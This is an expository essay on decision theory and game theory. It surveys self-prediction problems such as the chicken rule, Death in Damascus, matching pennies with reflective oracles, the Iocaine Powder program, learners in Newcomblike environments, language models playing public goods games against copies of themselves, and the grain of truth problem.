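Adding a little uncertainty often doesn't help. In a variation on the cosmic-ray example from Demski and Garrabrant, a robot almost always takes $5 instead of $10. It takes the $10 only when a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, and then does $100 worth of damage. The robot therefore expects to lose $90 overall if it takes the $10, so it takes the $5. Its estimate is accurate, because only damaged robots take the $10. But if undamaged robots avoid the $10 because of this estimate, they give up $5 each time.

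### Doing whatever one has proved one won't do

One remedy is to have the program check, before it compares its options, whether it can prove for any act that it won't do that act. If it finds such a proof, it contradicts the proof by doing the act immediately. Vladimir_Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, calls this a diagonal step, because it works like the contrary programs in diagonal arguments. Others call it the chicken rule, or playing chicken with the universe.

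If the program's proof system proves only truths, the program never carries out this threat, because doing so would make the conclusion of the proof that triggered it false. The threat also removes the spurious proofs. The program can prove that taking the 10 pays $10. If it could also prove that taking the 10 pays nothing, it could combine the two to prove that it won't take the 10. It would then take the 10, and its proof system would have proved a falsehood. So it can prove only the correct payoff. It can't prove which bill it will take, but it can prove what it will get if it takes each one, which is enough to choose between them.

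No ordinary program can always determine whether a statement has a proof, so the simplest version of the rule uses an imaginary oracle that can. Vladimir_Nesov also gives a version that searches for only a limited time, but its designer has to know in advance how long the honest proofs are. If an honest proof and a spurious one both have length *L* or less, the program can combine them into a proof, a few steps longer than 2*L*, that it won't do the act. The check must be long enough to find that proof. In the comments on the post, endoself objects that a longer check changes the program, which may make the honest proofs about it longer too. Vladimir_Nesov agrees this could happen and says the designer needs a value of *L* that is still an upper bound on their length after the change.

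The program must also give up some self-knowledge. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, complains that the program seems to be sabotaging itself on purpose, and doubts whether it would keep the rule if it could edit its own instructions. The loss is limited because the rule responds only to proofs, so a program with good evidence that it is 99% likely to take the 10 could keep that forecast.

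Benson-Tilsen nevertheless shows that, in one simple model, there is no other way to guarantee a good choice. The program in this model has an oracle, and for each bill it checks the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. If it could prove that it won't take the 10, it could prove that the 10 pays any amount, so it would record whichever amount it checked first. Suppose it checks $0 first for the 10 and $5 first for the 5. It then records $0 for the 10 and takes the 5, which makes the proof correct. If it instead checks $10 first for both bills, a proof that it won't take the 10 would lead it to record $10 for that bill and take it. No such proof can exist, so the program records the true payoffs.

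Checking the highest possible payoff first for every act therefore has the same effect as the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that this is the only search order that guarantees the best act for any payoffs. The result applies only to agents that know their search order and choose by proof alone. For agents that use probabilities, the obvious equivalent is to immediately do any act that has probability 0. But in one framework that Benson-Tilsen discusses, this may raise the probability only to an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than every positive real number.

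### Acting at random to learn what an act brings

Another remedy, called epsilon-exploration, is to choose each act at random with a small probability, ε. This keeps every act's probability above 0 and gives the agent experience of what each act brings. If Nora faces the two bills repeatedly, she soon learns what each one is worth. Taking the five once in every hundred choices costs her an average of five cents a choice.

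If the agent knew when a random trial was coming, it could treat the trials as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that makes the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take. This is similar to the chicken rule, but either a proof or a strong expectation can trigger it.

Experience from random trials can still mislead, because an act may have different consequences when it is part of the agent's normal behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if she could get away with it. Suppose the applicant is honest except in very rare random trials, and in one of these she steals a watch worth $500. The interviewer couldn't have foreseen the theft,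 and her employer may overlook it as a single lapse. She could conclude from this trial that stealing gains her $500. But if she therefore becomes a person who steals whenever she can, interviewers will notice and she won't get the job.

The trials go wrong here because someone else's prediction of her affects what she gets. With the dollar bills, nobody's prediction does, so a five is worth the same whether she takes it at random or on purpose.

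### Death in Damascus

When someone else's prediction does matter, an agent who avoids certainty may find that her preferred act changes each time she expects to do it. The standard example is a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory in 1978. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) retells it. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

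In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death keeps an appointment book, which he fills in weeks ahead using very reliable predictions of where people will be. The man knows this, and he will die only if he is in the city that Death has written down. Suppose that survival is worth 10 to him, death is worth 0 and the journey to Aleppo costs 1. Let *p* be his probability that he will go to Aleppo. If he trusts Death's predictions completely, *p* is also his probability that Death will be there. Causal decision theory then gives

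value of Aleppo = 10(1 − *p*) − 1

value of Damascus = 10*p*.

| Probability of going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | −1 | 10 |

Whether he expects to stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, the other city looks better. The two are equally good only when *p* is 0.45.

The problem arises only if Death predicts well enough. If Death is right at most 55% of the time, a man who is sure he will stay finds staying at least as good as going, so he can stay. An evidential reasoner can also stay, however good Death's predictions are. If he trusts those predictions completely, he expects to die in either city, and staying saves him the journey.

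Random trials would not help the man. Suppose that Death only fines the people he catches, so the man can play many times, and that Death can foresee the man's habits but not his random trials. If the man usually stays in Damascus, Death usually waits for him there, and the man's rare random trips to Aleppo go unpunished. He concludes from these trips that Aleppo is safe, but once he starts going there on purpose, Death will foresee this and wait for him.

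### Deliberation as a process in time

The man can revise his forecast as he thinks. We can model this with Skyrms's rule, which Joyce uses, if we add 1 to every payoff to keep the values from going negative. If the man starts with a probability of 0.2 for going to Aleppo, he moves to 0.4, then 0.444, then 0.449. If he starts at 0.8, he moves to 0.471, then 0.452. Either way he approaches 0.45, where neither city looks better, so he has no reason to revise further.

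He might instead overreact and become certain that he will do whatever currently looks best. Then he would forever swing between being certain he will go to Aleppo and being certain he will go to Damascus. According to Armendt, who draws on Skyrms, a man who revises continuously and raises an act's probability only when it looks better than average is sure to settle in this problem. If he revises in separate steps, he may swing back and forth unless the steps get smaller.

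Philosophers disagree about whether he has to wait until his leanings settle before he chooses. Joyce thinks a deliberator should use all the relevant information that is freely available. Each change in his leanings gives him new information about where Death will be, so he isn't ready to choose until he reaches 0.45. Arntzenius (2007) holds in *No Regrets* that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. A man who decides to go to Aleppo can foresee that he will soon wish he had stayed. According to Armendt, Arntzenius concludes that a rational person must always be at the balance point, and regards deliberation over time only as a way to see that such a point exists.

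Armendt himself adds no such requirement to causal decision theory. On his view, the man should do what looks best given the beliefs he has when his deliberation ends. If someone interrupts him when *p* is 0.2, he should go to Aleppo.

Armendt uses this view to answer an objection by Andy Egan. In Egan's example, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. Most people who shoot have a brain lesion that makes them miss, but Mary doubts that she will shoot, so she thinks she would hit. Causal decision theory therefore favours shooting, which Egan finds irrational. Armendt replies that it favours shooting only while she has those beliefs. Once she expects to shoot, she has reason to think she has the lesion, and the theory then favours not shooting. If she then expects not to shoot, it favours shooting again.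 Armendt suggests that Egan's intuition comes from following Mary's reasoning for only one step.

This is a good reply to the charge that the theory favours an act the agent herself expects to fail. But it makes the right act depend on when she happens to stop deliberating. Joyce and Arntzenius avoid this, though their requirement is hard to meet in practice because thinking takes time and the balance point in a complicated problem may be very hard to find.

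### Acting from the balance point

A man whose deliberation settles at 0.45 still has to spend tomorrow in one of the two cities, and his reasons don't favour either. *Dicing with death*, a blog post on the problem, concludes that if deliberation ends in indecision, something else has to break the tie, and Armendt advises him to "just pick".

This advice works less well if the man knows how he picks. Suppose he always stays at home when two options are tied. Once he remembers this, his probability of going to Aleppo falls to 0, and Aleppo looks better. If he intends to toss a fair coin, the probability is 0.5, which makes Aleppo worth 4 and Damascus 5, so he would rather stay than toss the coin. His probability can remain at 0.45 only if he doesn't know how he will break the tie, or knows that he will use a process that chooses Aleppo 45% of the time. By Armendt's account, Arntzenius has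 something like the second case in mind. He treats a choice made with a credence of 0.45 in Aleppo as a mixed act that leads there with that probability.

At the balance point, both cities have a value of 4.5. The man shouldn't expect to receive that much, because the calculation assumes a fixed probability of 0.45 that Death is in Aleppo, whichever city the man chooses. If Death foresaw how the man would break the tie, Death will be in the city the man chooses, and the man will get −1 if he goes to Aleppo and 0 if he stays. A man who goes to Aleppo 45% of the time would then average −0.45. His average therefore depends on how much Death can foresee.

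| How Death fills in the book | Man's average result |
|---|---|
| Foresees the final act and writes down that city | −0.45 |
| Foresees only the probability and writes down the likelier city | 4.05 |
| Foresees only the probability and picks a city at random with the same odds | 4.5 |

A defender of causal decision theory can say that the man should use the 4.5 only to compare the two cities, and should forecast his fate separately. But the figure also affects whether he takes a third option. Suppose he can pay 1 to choose by a fair coin whose result Death can't foresee. The coin would give him an average of 4.5 wherever Death waits, or 3.5 after the fee. At the balance point he refuses it, because each city seems to be worth 4.5. If Death foresees everything except the coin, the man has turned down 3.5 and will get at most 0. *Dicing with death* describes the only balance point in a problem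 of this kind as one where the man can't decide between the cities but is certain not to toss the coin.

In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) makes a related criticism of Arntzenius and Wallace, arguing that their account of mixed decisions relies, in many such cases, on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility. Armendt warns against trying to solve the original problem by giving the man a coin. He cites Paul Weirich's version, in which a coin cannot help because Death knows if the man has randomised and comes to find him wherever he is.

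### Keeping the choice out of its own reasons

The man's preferences would not keep changing if he stopped using his leanings as evidence about where Death is. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, argues that rational choice requires this kind of restraint. In his example, Eve is deciding whether to lend a friend $1,000. Refusing is worth 0 to her. Lending is worth 13 if he repays the money with the promised interest, 7 if he repays only the loan and −16 if he repays nothing. She gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which makes lending worth 8.9.

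Eve then meets Cassandra, who has an excellent record of predicting what people will do. Cassandra puts the probabilities at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, but predicts that Eve will lend the money anyway. Eve gives Cassandra's probabilities a weight of 0.8 and her own a weight of 0.2. Lending is now worth −0.86, so Eve should refuse. But refusing would make Cassandra's prediction false, so Cassandra would deserve less trust. If Cassandra's weight falls to 0.7, lending is worth 0.36, so Eve should lend. But lending would confirm the prediction and raise Cassandra's weight above 0.8, so Eve should refuse.

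Gaifman argues that Eve can't rely on an expert's advice to make a choice and also use that choice as evidence about the expert. She should leave the weight at 0.8 and refuse. The false prediction will count against Cassandra the next time Eve asks for her advice.

Gaifman's general rule, the acyclicity principle, is that an agent's reasons may refer to the acts open to her but not to her choosing one of them. He makes an exception for what other people will think of her choice. For example, someone may go to the airport to meet a friend mainly so that the friend will know she came. The principle rules out option-credences, as Levi and Spohn would like, at least for use in deliberation. If someone has left a decision to a coin, Gaifman lets her forecast the toss. He treats a person who estimates her chance of accepting a job offer in much the same way, as if she had handed the decision to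 a partner who acts on feeling. He can therefore allow ordinary self-predictions, but only by denying that they are about a choice the person is making.

If an agent believes that her choice has no bearing on some event, her probability for the event must not depend on that choice. Death filled in his book weeks ago, so the man may well believe that his choice has no bearing on what is written there. Suppose he starts with a probability of 0.2 that Death will be in Aleppo. By this principle, he should keep that figure however sure he becomes that he will go there. At that probability, Aleppo is worth 7 and Damascus 2, so he goes to Aleppo and has no reason to reconsider.

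The drawback is that the man ignores good evidence. As he packs for Aleppo, he still thinks there is an 80% chance that Death is in Damascus, although he knows that Death's book is nearly always right. A neighbour who sees him packing and knows about the book would conclude that Death is in Aleppo. The man will draw the same conclusion once he has chosen, when it is too late to help him.

Newcomb's problem raises the same difficulty. Eve may take a closed box alone, or take both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if he expected her to take it alone, and nothing if he expected her to take both. He is nearly always right. If Eve thinks her choice has no bearing on what is in the closed box, the principle tells her to ignore the link between her choice and the contents. She then takes both boxes, since that brings $1,000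 more whatever the closed box contains, and almost certainly finds the closed box empty. David Lewis, who thought it rational to take both, replied that it wasn't his fault that people who do so don't get rich. Gaifman finds the reply unconvincing. He asks whether Eve, after seeing so many correct predictions, can still maintain that her choice has no bearing on what she will find.

If she can't, the principle allows her to expect $1 million from taking only the closed box and $1,000 from taking both. Likewise, if the man in Damascus decides that his choice has a bearing on where Death will be, he may value Aleppo at −1 and Damascus at 0, and stay in Damascus. The principle stops him from going back and forth, but which city he chooses depends on his own judgement about whether his choice has that bearing.

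## Playing against a model of oneself

In the Death in Damascus problem, only Death's predictions count, because he filled in his appointment book weeks ago and the man can't outwit him. Both players in matching pennies gain by predicting each other, and the best predictor either could have is the other's own program.

### Two programs that have read each other

Fallenstein and colleagues imagine two computer programs with unlimited computing power playing matching pennies. Neither program uses chance, and each has the other's complete instructions. A standard result in computer science, Kleene's second recursion theorem, guarantees that we can write such a pair.

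Suppose each program predicts the other correctly and plays its best reply. Nora's program wins if the pennies match, and the pennies can come up in only four ways.

| Nora's program | Opponent's program | Who should have played differently |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | the opponent |
| heads | tails | Nora |
| tails | tails | the opponent |
| tails | heads | Nora |

In every row, one program loses a round it would have won by predicting correctly. So whatever the programs play, at least one of them predicted wrongly.

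One program can predict another by running it. But if Nora's program and her opponent's each start by running the other, each simulation contains another and neither program ever plays. Giving both players a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any ordinary program will eventually stop, doesn't help. A program that consults the oracle is no longer an ordinary program, so the oracle can't in general predict it.

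Fallenstein and colleagues quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who supposed that the players exchange their programs before the game. A general-purpose computer can predict any of these programs by running it, but according to Binmore it can't predict its opponents perfectly and "simultaneously participate in the action of the game". A spectator can run both programs and wait for the result, if there is one, but if a player tries this, an opponent predicting that player has to run the attempt too.

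### A player that asks one question

A reflective oracle removes the contradiction. It answers questions about programs that consult it, and may answer at random in borderline cases. Fallenstein and colleagues design a player that queries the oracle once and uses the answer as its move.

To write Nora's program this way, we count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. We then write a helper program, *E*, that outputs 1 with probability

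(value of heads − value of tails + 1)/2.

The value of heads is Nora's average result if we replace her move with heads and leave everything else, including her opponent, unchanged. *E* outputs 1 with probability greater than one half exactly when heads is the better move. So Nora's program queries the oracle on whether *E* outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then plays heads if the answer is "yes" and tails if it is "no". *E* has to run the opponent's program, but that program also does nothing except make one query, so every program stops.

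Let *x* be the probability that Nora plays heads and *y* the probability that her opponent does. Heads is worth *y* to her and tails 1 − *y*, so her helper program outputs 1 with probability *y*. For him, heads is worth 1 − *x* and tails *x*, so his helper outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*. There are three possibilities:

- If *y* is greater than one half, the oracle must always tell Nora "yes", so *x* is 1. His helper then never outputs 1, so the oracle must always tell him "no", and *y* is 0, which is a contradiction.
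- If *y* is less than one half, *x* is 0. His helper then always outputs 1, so *y* is 1, which is again a contradiction.
- If *y* is exactly one half, the oracle may answer Nora at random. It must do so with even odds, because any other *x* would make *y* either 0 or 1.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in games where each player has two acts, the probabilities of the oracle's answers form a Nash equilibrium if and only if those answers meet the conditions for a reflective oracle. With more than two acts, a player compares the first two, then compares the better one with the next, and so on.

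The players here are deterministic programs that get their randomness from the oracle, whereas ordinary game theory assumes that players can choose mixed strategies. Nora's program doesn't need a separate theory of opponents, because it treats her opponent as part of the world that *E* describes.

At equilibrium, Nora has no reason of her own to mix evenly, since heads and tails are equally good for her. In *My take on higher-order game theory*, the blogger Nisan asks what would happen if a player always chose heads when indifferent. The players' beliefs about each other could then never all be accurate. Nisan replies that a realistic player can't be sure that it is exactly indifferent, so it keeps computing its beliefs to greater precision until a tiny error tips it towards heads or tails. A player with a reflective oracle doesn't need such an error, because the oracle breaks the tie.

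The oracle also keeps each player's move hidden. Nora's opponent can learn the odds of her move, but if he asks the oracle the same question she asks, he gets an independent answer, which agrees with hers only half the time.

### Three opponents made from oneself

Nora's losses to an opponent with a model of her depend on what the model includes. Suppose she plays heads with probability *p* and the stake is a dollar a round.

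If her opponent knows her policy but not her random draws, he plays whichever side beats her more likely move, and she loses an average of |2*p* − 1| dollars a round.

He may instead run a copy of her program that receives the same random draws. He then knows her move in advance and plays the other side, so she loses a dollar every round, whatever *p* is. This works only if he uses the copy to predict her move. If the copy played in his place, it would make the same move as Nora, so the pennies would always match and she would win every round.

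His model may also be rough, predicting her move with some accuracy *a*. She wins when he guesses wrong and loses when he guesses right, so her average result is (1 − *a*) − *a*, or 1 − 2*a*. If he is right only 55% of the time, she still loses 10 cents a round on average.

The last formula covers all three opponents. When *p* is 0.7, an opponent who knows only her policy can be right at most 70% of the time, while one who also knows her draws is right every time.

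| What the opponent has | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her policy | 0 | −$0.40 | −$1 |
| Her policy and her draws | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |

An opponent may also fail to make full use of what he knows. If he plays tails only as often as Nora plays heads, she loses (2*p* − 1)² dollars a round, which is 16 cents at *p* = 0.7.

### Keeping the draws private

If Nora chooses each option with equal probability, publishing that policy doesn't hurt her as long as her random draws stay private. If her opponent learns each draw before playing, she loses every round.

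This has reportedly happened in contests between programs that play rock-paper-scissors. A reader of the technology site Slashdot recalled a cheating program that reconstructed the random number generator and won all 1,000 rounds against a random player. A commenter on Linch's blog post *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice* describes a similar trick from a college tournament, where students read the state of the opponent's random number generator and then ran the opponent's code with the same settings. Both accounts are only anecdotes, but the trick is easy to understand.

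A player can keep their moves private without choosing them at random. Linch uses memorised digits of pi, dividing each digit by three and playing rock for a remainder of 0, paper for 1 and scissors for 2. This looks random to most opponents, but anyone who knows the rule and the current place in the sequence can win every round. Even someone who knows only the rule has a small advantage in a long game. Four of the ten digits (0, 3, 6 and 9) give rock, so always playing paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30% if all the digits are equally common. Linch points out that the first zero doesn't appear until the 32nd digit, and most people stop playing long before that.

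A player may also believe that she mixes evenly when she doesn't. Suppose Nora puts her probability of heads at 0.5, but it is really 0.6. This is a very good forecast, since the error adds only about 0.03 bits to her log loss each round. But an opponent who knows her true policy will win an average of 20 cents a round, or about $20 over a hundred rounds. A player who really did mix evenly would lose at least that much about 3% of the time, so Nora may well blame bad luck.

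Counting how often she plays heads may not help her find the mistake. Suppose she plays heads and tails equally often but switches sides after 60% of rounds. An opponent who remembers her last move can predict the next one 60% of the time and win the same 20 cents. Linch gives the example of a player who repeats rock, paper, scissors forever. All three moves are equally common, but an opponent who looks for sequences can beat every move.

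### Iocaine Powder

Random play doesn't take advantage of a predictable opponent. As Bozsolik explains in *Opponent Modelling in RoShamBo*, against someone who always plays rock, a random player will win, lose and draw about 333 rounds each out of 1,000, while a player who spots the pattern will win almost all of them. In the first international contest for rock-paper-scissors programs, held in 1999, the random program finished in the middle of the field. Darse Billings, who organised the contest, told entrants that the aim was to predict the opponent "even while they're trying to do the same to you" (Billings, 1999).

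Dan Egnor's program Iocaine Powder won the contest. It came first in all 25 tournaments of the open competition and in all six sets of 25 tournaments between the best programs, according to a report quoted by Boing Boing (2002). The program is named after the poison in *The Princess Bride*, over which two characters fight a battle of wits. Egnor (2000) described the program in the journal of the International Computer Games Association, and Bozsolik uses that article to explain how it works.

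Iocaine Powder starts with a method, *P*, for predicting the opponent's next move from the moves so far. But the opponent may have guessed how the program will use the prediction, or may be using *P* to predict the program's moves. So the program also applies *P* with the two players' positions swapped, which Bozsolik calls *P*′, to predict its own next move as an opponent using *P* would.

Suppose both forecasts are "rock". Each one leads to three variants.

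| Variant | What it assumes the opponent will do | What it plays |
|---|---|---|
| *P*.0 | play rock, as *P* predicts | paper |
| *P*.1 | expect that paper, so play scissors | rock |
| *P*.2 | expect that rock, so play paper | scissors |
| *P*′.0 | expect Iocaine Powder to play rock, so play paper | scissors |
| *P*′.1 | expect those scissors, so play rock | paper |
| *P*′.2 | expect that paper, so play scissors | rock |

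A further step from *P*.2 leads back to paper, the move that *P*.0 recommends, so there is no need to continue. The same is true of *P*′.2. Linch lost a game to a friend who reasoned like *P*′.0. Linch had read that rock is a popular opening move and challenged the friend, who had seen the same statistics. The friend guessed that Linch would expect rock and play paper, so the friend played scissors.

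The variant *P*′.0 uses self-prediction against an opponent. Suppose the opponent always plays the move that beats Iocaine Powder's most frequent move so far. If that move is rock, the opponent will play paper. Iocaine Powder can count its own moves in the same way, predict the paper and play scissors. Its forecast that it would play rock is then false, but the forecast only had to match the opponent's, so an accurate model of the opponent's model is more useful here than an accurate model of oneself.

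A player can also try to shape what the opponent expects. In *Sanity and Survival*, Hofstadter (1985) describes doing this in Undercut, a game that rewards naming the number just below the other player's. He would name 4 several times to lure his friend Robert into naming 3, planning to name 2 on the same turn. Robert knew about this ploy and had his own ways of pretending to fall for it.

The six variants recommend each of the three moves twice, so they are useless without a way to choose between them. Iocaine Powder tracks how well each variant would have done in past rounds and uses the most successful. This relies on the opponent's habits changing slowly, so the program also compares scores over different periods, such as the last 10, 100 or 1,000 rounds. It also has several methods of prediction. One finds the opponent's most common move, and another searches the record for earlier sequences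 like the latest one. The program scores random guessing as a method too. If a stronger opponent beats all the other methods, random guessing will have the best record and Iocaine Powder will switch to it, which limits its losses.

Bozsolik notes that Iocaine Powder does nothing to disguise its play, so a program written specifically to beat it would probably succeed. Iocaine Powder came third in the second contest, in 2000, according to ICGA's *Roshambo*. The programmer of a rival called Phasenbott had already tested extra levels of second-guessing and found that only the first couple were worthwhile. The same programmer explains, in a source code comment that MetaFilter's *Iocaine Powder* (2019) reproduces, that if none of the basic strategies fits the opponent, Iocaine Powder's play becomes so subtle that it is effectively random.

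### Learning against an opponent who knows the policy

An agent might also learn to mix evenly from wins and losses alone. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose rewards depend on their policy as well as their acts. For example, other drivers may learn that a certain type of self-driving car is timid and start cutting in front of it, although they can't tell what any particular car will do next. Bell and colleagues think such situations will be common for AI systems, because someone who has a system's source code may know the odds of each act without knowing which one the system will choose.

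Their learners estimate the reward for each act and tend to choose the act with the highest estimate. An epsilon-greedy learner chooses that act except on occasional trials, when it chooses at random. A softmax learner chooses each act with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*/*T*), where *Q* is the estimated reward and *T* is a number called the temperature. As the temperature falls, the learner favours the act with the highest estimate more strongly, but it can still choose the acts about equally often if their estimates stay close enough.

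Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, then, given that policy, no act is better than the ones the learner takes. Philosophers call a choice with this property ratifiable. In a version of Death in Damascus where the journey carries no penalty and Death picks each city with the same probability as the man does, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability, which is also the best policy.

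An epsilon-greedy learner can never settle on an even mix, because at any given time it is more likely to choose one city than the other. Death usually waits in the more likely city, so the learner keeps switching between the two.

Suppose Nora learns matching pennies this way, with random trials making up 1% of her play, against an opponent who always knows her current policy. She loses about 98 cents a round. If her favourite alternates between heads and tails, she may well play each half the time in the long run. Her record would then look like even mixing, although her policy always favours one side.

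Softmax learners do better. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version of the problem in which the man gets 5 instead of 0 if Death catches him in Aleppo. The only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which makes both cities worth about 6.7. In many thousands of simulated runs, the learners reliably found this policy if their temperature fell slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also report that some learners of this general type learn to choose each move with equal probability in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy.

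Even slow cooling doesn't always work. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which only an even mix is ratifiable, but the rewards push a softmax learner away whenever it gets close to that mix. They prove that the learner almost surely never settles.

They suspect the same of a simpler game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the same probabilities as the learner but picks its moves independently. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The learner's best policy is to always play the same move, since the opponent will then do the same and every round will be a draw. But this policy isn't ratifiable, because a learner that always plays rock finds in its trials that paper wins. Mixing evenly is ratifiable, but it loses an average of 3 points a round. In simulations, epsilon-greedy learners swung from one move to another, staying with each for longer and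 longer.

Facing one's own policy is less of a problem when both players want to match. In another of their games, each player gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b* and nothing otherwise. Against an opponent who uses the same odds but draws separately, always choosing *a* and always choosing *b* are both ratifiable, so a learner might settle on *b* and get 1 when it could get 2. A mix with a one-third chance of *a* is also ratifiable, but it averages only 0.67 because the players often fail to match. If they shared their draws, they would always match and the same mix would average 1.33, so the leak that hurts Nora in matching pennies would help her here.

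### Telling language models that they face themselves

Cooperation with a copy also raises the question of whether a player should expect the copy to do whatever she does. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested whether language models play differently when told in their instructions that the other player is the same model.

The experimenters used a public goods game with 20 rounds. In each round, a player receives 10 points, chooses how many to keep, and contributes the rest to a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally among the players. With two players, each point a player contributes returns only 0.8 points to her, so she earns the most by keeping everything, whatever the other player does. But each player gets 16 points if both contribute everything, compared with 10 if both keep everything.

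In the first experiment, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. Long and Teplica told each model either that it was playing "one other AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing a model with its own name. They also told each model to prioritise collective welfare, told it to maximise its own payoff, or gave it only the rules. They ran 100 games for each combination of these prompts under each description of the opponent. Every round, they reminded the models of the rules and the opponent's identity, and asked for their reasoning before they contributed.

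The second experiment used the same pairs with reworded instructions. This time the models got no reminders and gave no reasoning. The table shows how many more points per round each model contributed, on average, when the instructions gave its own name.

| Model | First experiment, both collective | First experiment, both selfish | Second experiment, both collective | Second experiment, both selfish |
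|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

In the first experiment, all four models became less generous under the collective prompt and more generous under the selfish one. Long and Teplica suggest that the models may have been thinking about an opponent with equal abilities, which their reasoning occasionally mentioned. But the effects were much smaller in the second experiment, and several changed direction. When Sonnet 4 was selfish and GPT-4o collective, for example, Sonnet 4 went from contributing 3.85 points more to contributing 0.32 points less. This suggests that much of the original effect came from the wording, the request for reasoning, or the repeated reminders about the rules and the opponent, which Sonnet 4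 complained about in one game.

In a third experiment, four copies of the same model actually played one another, in 50 games for each prompt and condition. Under the collective prompt, Sonnet 4 now contributed up to about 2.5 points more when the instructions named it, and Llama 4 up to 1.5 points more. Under the selfish prompt, Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more when named, while Llama 4 contributed less. None of GPT-4o's differences was statistically significant. The models faced copies of themselves in both conditions, so only the instructions could have caused the differences.

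It is less clear whether the models understood that they were facing themselves. The instructions gave a name, such as "GPT-4o", and left each model to recognise it as its own. In one game, Sonnet 4 reasoned that the name "Claude Sonnet 4" suggested it was playing "another AI" rather than a human. Long and Teplica also never named a different model, so any specific name might have had a similar effect. They did not ask the models to predict their own contributions, which would have shown whether a model that expected to be generous also expected generosity from its copy.

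## Agents that learn to predict themselves and others together

Suppose Nora and her opponent play matching pennies repeatedly, and neither knows how the other chooses. Nora lists the strategies he might be using and gives each one a weight. After every round she revises the weights by Bayes' rule, then plays the best side given her forecast. He does the same with the strategies she might be using.

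In matching pennies, Nora and her opponent might each believe that the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Nora wants the pennies to match, so she plays whichever side he has played more often. He wants them to differ, so he plays the opposite of whichever side she has played more often. Both beliefs are wrong, because each player's choices depend on the history of the game, and neither player considers rules of that kind.

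### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players like these learn to predict each other if each gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy, a condition they called a grain of truth. If both players also choose their best responses, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

The grain can be very small. If Nora gives her opponent's real strategy a weight of *w*, then according to a bound that Meulemans and colleagues use, her total expected log loss is at most −log₂ *w* bits more than that of someone who knew his strategy. For a weight of one in a thousand, the limit is about ten bits, however long they play.

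The condition is much harder to satisfy for both players at once. If Nora's strategy is missing from her opponent's list, he can add it. But this changes his forecasts and therefore his best response, which may now be missing from her list. If she adds it, her best response changes, and his list may be incomplete again. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this can go on forever. The grain of truth problem is to find a class of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs over that same class.

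Some solutions use lists that are too small to be interesting. If two players are at a Nash equilibrium and each one's list contains only the other's strategy, both lists are correct, but neither player has anything to learn. A list of all possible strategies would be too large, because there are uncountably many of them and no prior can give each one a positive probability.

Kalai and Lehrer gave a more useful example based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. They play repeatedly, and every strategy in the class cooperates until a certain round or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. If Nora is fairly sure that her opponent will start defecting in round 20, her best response may be to start in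 round 19, and that strategy is in the class too. Wyeth and colleagues note that this works whatever weights the players start with, but only for this one game.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein gave the first solution with a large class in 2016, and Wyeth and colleagues have since corrected and extended it. The class contains every strategy that a program can follow with access to a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that consult it. This includes every strategy that an ordinary program can follow. The class also includes both a weighted mixture of all its strategies, which Nora can use to forecast an unknown opponent, and a best response to that forecast. Her opponent can use the same mixture, so each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the other.

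### Two impossibility results

This solution appears to contradict two earlier results. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, for repeated games like matching pennies, no class of strategies can satisfy all of these conditions:

1. Learnability: each player learns to predict the other's moves.
2. Caution and symmetry: the class also contains simple variations on its strategies, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
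3. Purity: for every strategy that uses chance, the class contains a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the first gives more than some minimum probability.
4. Consistency: each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

The conflict resembles a diagonal argument. Suppose Nora's nearly best response is in the class. By purity, the class contains a deterministic version of it and, by symmetry, also a strategy that makes the winning reply to that version in every round. If she plays the deterministic version against an opponent using that strategy, she loses every round, but she would have found a better response if she had learned to predict him.

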